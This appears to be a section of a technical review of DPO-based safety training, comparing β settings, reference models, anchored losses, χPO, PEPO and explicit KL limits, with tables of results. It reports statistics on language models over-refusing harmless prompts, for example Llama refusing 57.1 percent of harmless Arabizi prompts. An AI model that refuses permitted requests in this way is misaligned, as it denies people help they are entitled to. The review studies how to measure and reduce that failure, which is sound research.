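Only a change in the reward can bring refusals below the reference's rate. This matters most when the reference already over-refuses, because a stronger penalty (a higher β) then preserves more of the over-refusal. For example, if the reference refuses 20 percent of the time and the helpful answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the refusal's, the optimum refuses 0.2 percent of the time at β = 0.1 but 8 percent at β = 0.5.

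The evidence that harmless data matter is clearest for SFT, where adding them reduced nearly blanket refusal to refusal rates of roughly 9 to 36 percent. The evidence is weaker for DPO because Zbib and colleagues included harmless pairs in every run, and changing the type of pair had no consistent effect. The choice of prompts may matter more than their number. When Zbib and colleagues tested the SFT models on prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, Llama refused 57.1 percent of the harmless ones, up from 49.6 percent before SFT, even though 95 percent of its training examples were harmless. The judge was less accurate on Arabizi, but the result suggests that harmless examples mainly prevent over-refusal on prompts that resemble them.

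The reference's refusal rate is a less reliable guide to the rate after DPO than the calculation suggests. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma refused more harmless prompts than Llama before DPO and still did after every version of it. But in the Arabic study, Fanar had the lowest refusal rate after SFT, at 14.0 percent, and the highest after DPO on helpful–helpful pairs, at 30.1 percent.

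How β affects over-refusal is the least certain of the three. All four studies fixed it at 0.1, and none compared DPO with an otherwise identical loss without the reference. Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β in the Llama-3.1 work described earlier, and found that a larger value did not reliably keep benchmark results near the reference's. To isolate the constraint's effect, researchers would have to repeat one DPO run with the same pairs, starting model and number of updates, first at several values of β and then with the reference's log-odds set to zero. They would also have to measure refusals and KL on harmless prompts outside the training data.

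## Stronger constraints and what they achieve

Researchers have run a version of that experiment on general instructions, but not on refusals. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained models at several values of β and also removed the reference from the loss. The choice of β strongly affected quality, but no value of β restrains answers that the data do not cover. Other remedies keep the probability of the preferred answer from falling, replace the KL penalty, or measure KL directly on prompts where the model should not change.

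### Choosing β and the reference

The experiments began with two 7B models that had already gone through SFT, one built on Mistral and one from the Tulu 2 family. Each model served as its own reference. Training made three passes through UltraFeedback, and Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Scores are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The table also shows how often the trained model gave the preferred answer in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one:

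| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: preferred more likely | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: preferred more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate | 68.0% |

The best β was between 0.01 and 0.02, below the usual 0.1, but the safe range below that was narrow. Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 left Tulu 2 worse than before DPO, and lowering it to 0.005 made its output degenerate. This failure did not show up in ranking accuracy, since the degenerate model ranked the preferred answer higher more often than the best Tulu 2 model did. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β also left more tokens with probabilities far from the reference's, which they suggest made the model unstable.

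Because the sweep stops at 0.1, it shows the danger of a weak constraint but not the benefit of an unusually strong one.

One test of the reference itself used the model's own log-probability as the reward, which amounts to setting the reference's log-odds to zero. This version did not outperform DPO at DPO's best β. With β tuned, DPO also outperformed ORPO, a reference-free method that had been reported to beat it. The reference therefore seems to help with general quality, and comparisons that use a default β can understate how well DPO works.

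A stronger model can also serve as the reference, but in the reported experiments this helped only when it resembled the model being trained, probably in architecture or pretraining data. The two models did not need to share a tokenizer.

### Adjusting β during training

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, lets β change as training proceeds. The method, DualLoop-DPO, sets β for each batch to

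β = β_base · (1 + λ · H),

where H measures the model's uncertainty on the batch and λ is 4. At H = 0.5, β is three times β_base. The method also compares a running average of KL with a target and updates the base value:

β_base ← β_base · exp( η · (KL_average − KL_target) / KL_target ).

With η = 0.01 and KL at twice its target, β_base grows by 1 percent per step, or about 3.3-fold over the 120 steps Chai used.

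This update assumes that a larger β reduces drift, yet Chai also writes that a high β causes drift by amplifying the gradient. Both can be true at different points in training. A pair's gradient is proportional to β · σ(−βg), where g is the shift in log-odds since the start. At g = 0, the gradient is ten times as large with β = 1 as with β = 0.1. Once g reaches a little over 3 nats, the gradient is smaller with β = 1. A short run may end before the larger β starts to restrain the model, although optimisers such as Adam cancel much of the initial difference.

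Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs, with one random seed. Two judge models preferred DualLoop-DPO's answers to the starting model's in 87 percent of comparisons, and to fixed-β DPO's in 86 percent. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the judges chose the safer answer, DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5 percent of comparisons with the starting model, so safety got worse. It won 83.3 percent of comparisons with fixed-β DPO, so adapting β may have limited the damage.

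Chai used a KL target of 0.04 but does not specify whether this is per token or per answer. A KL of 0.04 nats per answer would limit the average change in any probability to about 14 percentage points. If both models sampled their answers, the trained model could then win at most about 64 percent of comparisons. A win rate of 87 percent therefore means that the models moved further than the target, that the target was per token, or that they did not sample in the ordinary way. Chai does not report the final KL, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

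DualLoop-DPO's win rate against two other methods that adapt β also varied by judge, from about 91 percent with GPT-4o-mini to only 64 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Why a larger β does not repair missing coverage

On the earlier harmful prompt, the reference refuses 30 percent of the time, complies almost 70 percent of the time and writes nonsense once in a million. A model that refuses 0.3 percent of the time, complies 0.7 percent and writes nonsense 99 percent has the same odds of refusal over compliance as the reference. Its margin is therefore zero, and its DPO loss is 0.69 at every β, the same as the reference's.

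Raising β narrows the range of odds that fit the data. At very large values, the odds must match the reference's, as they do in both models. DPO multiplies only the margin by β, whereas the RLHF objective multiplies the KL itself, so raising β from 0.1 to 1 in RLHF would increase the nonsense model's penalty from about 1.4 to 14 reward points.

Adaptive β has the same limit. DualLoop-DPO can detect drift by measuring KL, but it then rescales the margins of the recorded pairs, and those margins do not show which other texts gained probability. HyPO avoids this by penalising the log-ratio of each sampled answer directly.

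### Holding up the preferred answer

The simplest anchor adds a supervised term to the DPO loss:

DPO loss − α · log π(y_w).

The second part of the loss rises when the preferred answer's probability falls. In the SORRY-Bench experiment by Razin and colleagues, such a term prevented the drop in refusals. The term needs no extra sampling, but its weight α requires tuning, and a large α makes training resemble SFT on the preferred answers.

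DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability:

−log σ( margin − β · λ · max(0, log [π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)]) ).

DPO-Positive discourages likelihood displacement but does not rule it out. Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 5, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer by 12. The ordinary DPO margin is 1, but the penalty is also 1, so the loss is no better than at the start. The loss would improve if the rejected answer's log-probability fell more than six times as much as the preferred answer's.

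N-DPO (Im et al., 2026) also keeps the probability of answers from falling, but it uses length-normalised values. Normalising matters because a 10-nat drop in log-probability averages 0.1 nats per token over a 100-token answer but 1 nat per token over a 10-token refusal.

None of these anchors bounds the KL on other text. In the refusal example, suppose the model still refuses 30 percent of the time but complies only 0.03 percent of the time and writes nonsense otherwise. The DPO-Positive penalty is then zero and the DPO loss is again 0.38, but the reverse KL is 9.4 nats.

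With long answers, an anchor covers even less of the distribution. A 100-token answer at one nat per token has a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Even if training raises its log-probability by 30 nats, its probability remains below one in 10³⁰, and almost all of the KL depends on other texts. An anchor helps beyond the recorded answer only to the extent that the network generalises from it. Li and colleagues found a case where that generalisation was not enough, and DPO-Positive and N-DPO left most of the displaced probability on a single repeated token.

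Raising the log-probabilities of many answers sampled from the reference is equivalent, on average, to minimising the forward KL from the reference, up to a constant. Huang and colleagues discuss this version as DPO+SFT. It would penalise the original nonsense model heavily, because that model has almost stopped giving the reference's usual answers. But a model that wrote nonsense half the time and otherwise copied the reference would have a forward KL of only 0.69 nats, compared with a reverse KL of 6.2 nats.

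Guarantees for DPO+SFT also require the set of candidate models to be convex, meaning that mixing the output probabilities of any two candidates gives another candidate. Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not generally meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that DPO+SFT can fail to prevent over-optimisation without it.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, compared losses with and without anchors on a tool-use task, where a model had to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that it could not answer. CPO uses no reference model but includes a supervised term. Cal-DPO sets a separate target for each answer. The preferred answer's target is 1/(2β) above its log-probability under the reference model, and the rejected answer's is the same distance below (5 nats at β = 0.1). Because the targets are separate, a fall shared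 by both answers raises the loss.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct use the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a category the model finds with how often its choice of that category is correct:

| Loss | F1, unable to answer | F1, follow-up question | Wrongly answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 72.4 | 5.3% |
| SimPO | 76.7 | 72.3 | 3.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 81.9 | 72.8 | 1.0% |
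| CPO | 86.7 | 72.9 | 0.4% |

Both anchored losses improved scores in the category closest to a refusal and hardly changed those for follow-up questions. On a second model, xLAM-2-1b, the gain over DPO in that first category shrank to between 1 and 2.5 points, although the researchers did not retune the settings for it. They evaluated the models by comparing the probabilities of four given answers, so a breakdown in generated text would not show up in these scores.

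### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The new penalty depends on the average of the ratio π/π_ref rather than the average of its logarithm. For the original nonsense model, the average ratio is about 980,000 and the KL is 13.6 nats.

Their method, χPO, keeps DPO's form but replaces log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, with

φ(z) = z + log z.

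The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( β · φ[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · φ[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

with the difference clipped to a fixed range. At β = 0.1, suppose the rejected answer's probability does not change. To reach a margin of 1, DPO has to raise the preferred answer by 10 nats, while χPO needs only about 2.2. If the preferred answer stays where it is and the rejected one falls, χPO needs 9 nats, almost as many as DPO. The new term therefore mainly limits how much probability an answer can gain.

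If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal model under the stronger constraint can make no answer more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant factor. Under KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11, ignoring the constant factor, and about 22,000.

The difference could matter for over-refusal. The table applies both penalties to the kind of prompts considered earlier, with β = 0.1:

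| Prompt | Reward lead of refusal | Refusal rate, reference | Optimum with KL | Optimum with chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.5 | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Harmful | 1 | 30% | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| Harmful | 1 | 2% | 99.8% | 17% |

When the reference already refuses harmful prompts fairly often, the chi-squared term blocks most of the unwanted increase in refusals on the harmless prompt and almost none of the wanted increase on the harmful one. When the reference rarely refuses either prompt, the term blocks both increases. This suggests that χPO would work best after an SFT stage that has already taught the model which requests to refuse, but nobody seems to have tested χPO on refusals.

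χPO's loss still depends only on the recorded pairs. In the original example, it is 0.29 for the refusing model and 0.38 for the nonsense model, while DPO's loss is the same for both. But the nonsense model's χPO loss would also be 0.29 if its probability of complying fell to about 4 in 10 million.

The theoretical guarantee excludes such models by assuming that the implicit rewards of any two possible answers, computed with φ, differ by at most V. For the nonsense model, they differ by about 99,000 reward points, compared with 2.5 under DPO's logarithm. Huang and colleagues note that developers can measure this range and control it by clipping. However, clipping the recorded pairs does not check answers that never appear in the data.

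Given that assumption, the model's expected reward falls short of a comparison model's by at most an amount proportional to

V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate models and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C is the average ratio π/π_ref over the comparison model's answers. For the refusing model C is only 3.3, so the guarantee allows a useful comparison with it, however badly the data cover other models. DPO's guarantees instead depend on the worst-covered model that training could produce. In an example that Huang and colleagues construct, every value of β leaves DPO either prone to over-optimisation or too close to the reference.

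Several other assumptions limit the result:

- Both answers in each pair come from the reference model.
- As in DPO's derivation, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent the optimum.
- The stated rate requires setting β with knowledge of C. Without it, C replaces √C in the bound.

The factor e^(2R) also grows quickly, from 7.4 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5.

### Distilling a separate reward model

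Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024 to fit an explicit reward model first and then train the language model to reproduce its reward differences. For two answers, the loss is

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β · log [π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] + β · log [π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] )².

Each pair therefore has a finite target, as in IPO. IPO uses the same target for every pair, whereas distillation allows a small target for two nearly equal answers and a large one for answers that differ greatly. However, distillation requires training a second model, and its loss still doesn't penalize any fall in probability that both answers share.

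To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues also use a family of reward models. The language model has to fit at least one of them, and a forward KL term holds it near the reference. This is a form of pessimism, the principle that a model should not rely on rewards that the data leave uncertain. The protection depends on the family including a good reward model. If every reward model in the family overrates refusals on harmless prompts, using several would not correct the error. Huang and colleagues group this approach with DPO+SFT, so their objection about convexity also applies to its guarantee.

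### Requiring several models to agree

Both χPO and DPO+SFT assume that the data come from the reference or from another distribution that developers know. Public preference datasets often contain answers from many models, including commercial ones whose probabilities are unavailable. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop that assumption with a method called PEPO:

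1. Split the pairs into L equal parts.
2. Train a separate small adapter on each part, using DPO with a positive offset added to the margin. The offset lowers the margin that a pair needs.
3. For each answer, take the lowest probability that any of the L models gives it, after a correction that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale.
4. Rescale these values so that they add up to one.

Ignoring the correction, suppose one model gives refusal, compliance and nonsense probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and another gives them about 70 percent, 30 percent and one in a million. After step 4, the probabilities are 67 percent, 33 percent and about one in a million. An answer that only one model has learned to favour therefore ends up with almost no probability.

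This addresses drift that varies between runs, which Rafailov and colleagues observed in their small path-choosing network, but it would not remove an error that all the models share. In the main collapse experiments by Li and colleagues, all three runs of a setting ended up repeating the same token. Labels that favour refusal too strongly would also affect every part of the data.

PEPO's guarantee has nearly the same form as χPO's. The shortfall is at most proportional to

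√( C · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of pairs, |X| the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible answers. Here C compares the comparison model with the unknown distribution that produced the data. Developers need to know neither that distribution nor C.

The proof covers only a tabular setting, in which the model can set every probability separately. The bound is meaningless for free text because |A| is far too large. The theorem also requires many models, 51 for 1,000 prompts with ten answers each and a 5 percent chance of failure. In the experiments, two or three were enough to stop the win rate from falling in later epochs, as it did under DPO. Splitting the data further made two of the models worse.

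Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and compared each method at its best epoch, using the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO+SFT | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be noise from the choice of test prompts. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, which violates the assumptions of the other two methods. The table also uses the best epoch for each method, which hides any later decline, so it compares peak quality rather than resistance to over-optimisation.

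PEPO generates text more slowly because it runs several models. An exact version draws whole answers from one model and rejects those to which the others assign low probability, which takes longest where the models' probabilities differ most. The main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the models' probabilities token by token. Neither version produces a single checkpoint, so PEPO cannot easily serve as an intermediate stage before reinforcement learning.

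Barla and colleagues also suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" when too many drafts fail. In safety training, disagreement about harmless requests might then lead to over-refusal.

### Explicit KL on harmless prompts

In the methods so far, the penalty makes no distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, although developers want large changes on the former and small ones on the latter. Hounie and colleagues separate them. Their method minimises the average KL from the reference on ordinary instructions, subject to two limits:

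- For every harmful training prompt, the probability of a standard refusal must be at least ε_U.
- For every harmless training prompt, the probability of that refusal must be at most ε_H.

In practice, the limits apply to the average log-probability per token. The limit for harmless prompts was −2, which corresponds to a typical token probability of at most 13.5 percent. A ten-token refusal would have a total probability of at most about 2 in a billion.

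Each training prompt has its own multiplier, which sets how strongly its limit counts in the loss. The multiplier grows while the prompt violates the limit and shrinks once the prompt satisfies it with room to spare, so prompts the model already handles well have little effect on training. A single limit on the average would allow large violations on a few difficult prompts if the others compensated. On test prompts in the safety experiment, the mean constraint value among the worst 5 percent was 0.31 with average limits and 0.09 with separate limits.

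Storing one number per prompt takes little memory, and in a separate experiment on ranking search results, the method took no longer per epoch than its alternatives. The method requires harmful prompts with refusals, a set of harmless prompts, and a reference whose behaviour on the harmless prompts is worth keeping.

The reference in the safety experiment was a 7B Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction examples, without safety data. Hounie and colleagues compared their method with SafeDPO at three offsets:

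| Method | KL on harmless prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | Harmful prompts refused | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, offset 2 | 1.35 | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.6% |
| SafeDPO, offset 5 | 0.80 | 32.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% |
| SafeDPO, offset 10 | 2.69 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Explicit KL, average limits | 0.17 | 41.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Explicit KL, limits per prompt | 0.15 | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |

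The win rate compares each model with the reference. The model trained with separate limits gave harmless answers to nearly all the harmful test questions and lost 5 points of win rate. SafeDPO with offset 10 lost 34 points and was still less safe.

The version with average limits came close to the one with separate limits for each prompt on every measure, so most of the advantage in this table seems to come from the explicit KL and refusal targets, not from treating each prompt separately. In a second table, however, with averages and spreads, average limits gave a KL of 5 and only 78 percent harmless answers, while separate limits gave a KL of 0.2 and 96 percent harmless answers, with a much smaller spread. The main benefit of separate limits may therefore be stability.

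SafeDPO's results also varied widely. In the second table, SafeDPO with an offset of 10 has a KL of 1 ± 1 and gives 47 ± 30 percent harmless answers, so the KL of 2.69 and the 78.6 percent above probably come from an unusual run.

The comparison was not matched in other ways either. Hounie and colleagues trained all methods with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ten passes through the data, and varied only the offset for SafeDPO. They report neither SafeDPO's β nor the pairs it trained on. If those pairs contained no ordinary instructions, SafeDPO had no data to keep it near the reference on the prompts where they measured KL. The experiment therefore shows that the explicit method can combine safety with a small KL, but not how much worse a well-tuned SafeDPO would be.

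The KL figures come from held-out prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Hounie and colleagues do not describe the estimator or say whether the values are per token or per answer. Their notation suggests that they compute KL along recorded answers instead of sampling new ones. If so, a small KL does not rule out drift in the model's own answers.

Even a small average KL per answer would allow some over-refusal. Raising the refusal rate on a harmless prompt from 2 to 75 percent requires a KL of at least 2.39 nats, so an average of 0.15 nats would allow this on about 6 percent of prompts. The limit on refusals for each harmless prompt is meant to prevent this, but it covers only the standard wording, so a model could still refuse in other words.

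Hounie and colleagues did not run XSTest or OR-Bench, so it is unknown whether the limits hold on borderline prompts. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, few of which resemble harmful ones. The refusal test may also overstate the method's safety, since it detects refusals by opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" and covers the same three categories of harm as the training data. The separate harmlessness classifier supports the safety result on a different dataset.

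Limits on training prompts do not always carry over to new ones. When Hounie and colleagues first trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the separate limits changed the model's behaviour on the training prompts but hardly at all on test prompts. They then built the cleaner dataset used for the results above. In the tool-use experiment, separate limits did generalise, and raised the F1 score for follow-up questions to 77.2, compared with 72.4 for DPO.

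### Tests against the four failures

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on general quality, and few on the failures of safety training. The table includes the remedies from earlier sections. A dash means that none of the studies discussed reports a test:

| Remedy | Over-refusal | Loss of refusals | Generation collapse | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger fixed β | Unclear | Unclear | β of 0.01 or more avoided the breakdown seen at 0.005 | No reliable help in a small reinforcement learning test |
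| Adaptive β | – | Answers judged less safe than the starting model's | – | – |
| IPO | – | Refusals fell as under DPO | – | – |
| HyPO | – | – | – | – |
| Supervised term | – | Prevented the drop in two models | – | – |
| DPO-Positive, N-DPO | – | – | Did not prevent takeover by one token | – |
| χPO | – | – | – | – |
| Reward distillation | – | – | – | – |
| PEPO | – | – | – | – |
| CHES filtering | – | Raised refusals in two models | – | – |
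| Hiding and penalising the shared offset | – | – | Prevented single-token collapse in four base models | – |
| MARA with forward KL | – | – | – | More distinct answers, in reinforcement learning |
| Harmless examples in SFT | Prevented near-blanket refusal in five models | Kept refusals of harmful prompts near 90% | – | – |
| SafeDPO | Refused 12.4% of safe XSTest prompts | Answered all unsafe XSTest prompts safely | – | – |
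| Explicit KL with limits per prompt | Small loss on ordinary requests; borderline prompts untested | Raised refusals from 0 to 99.8% | – | – |
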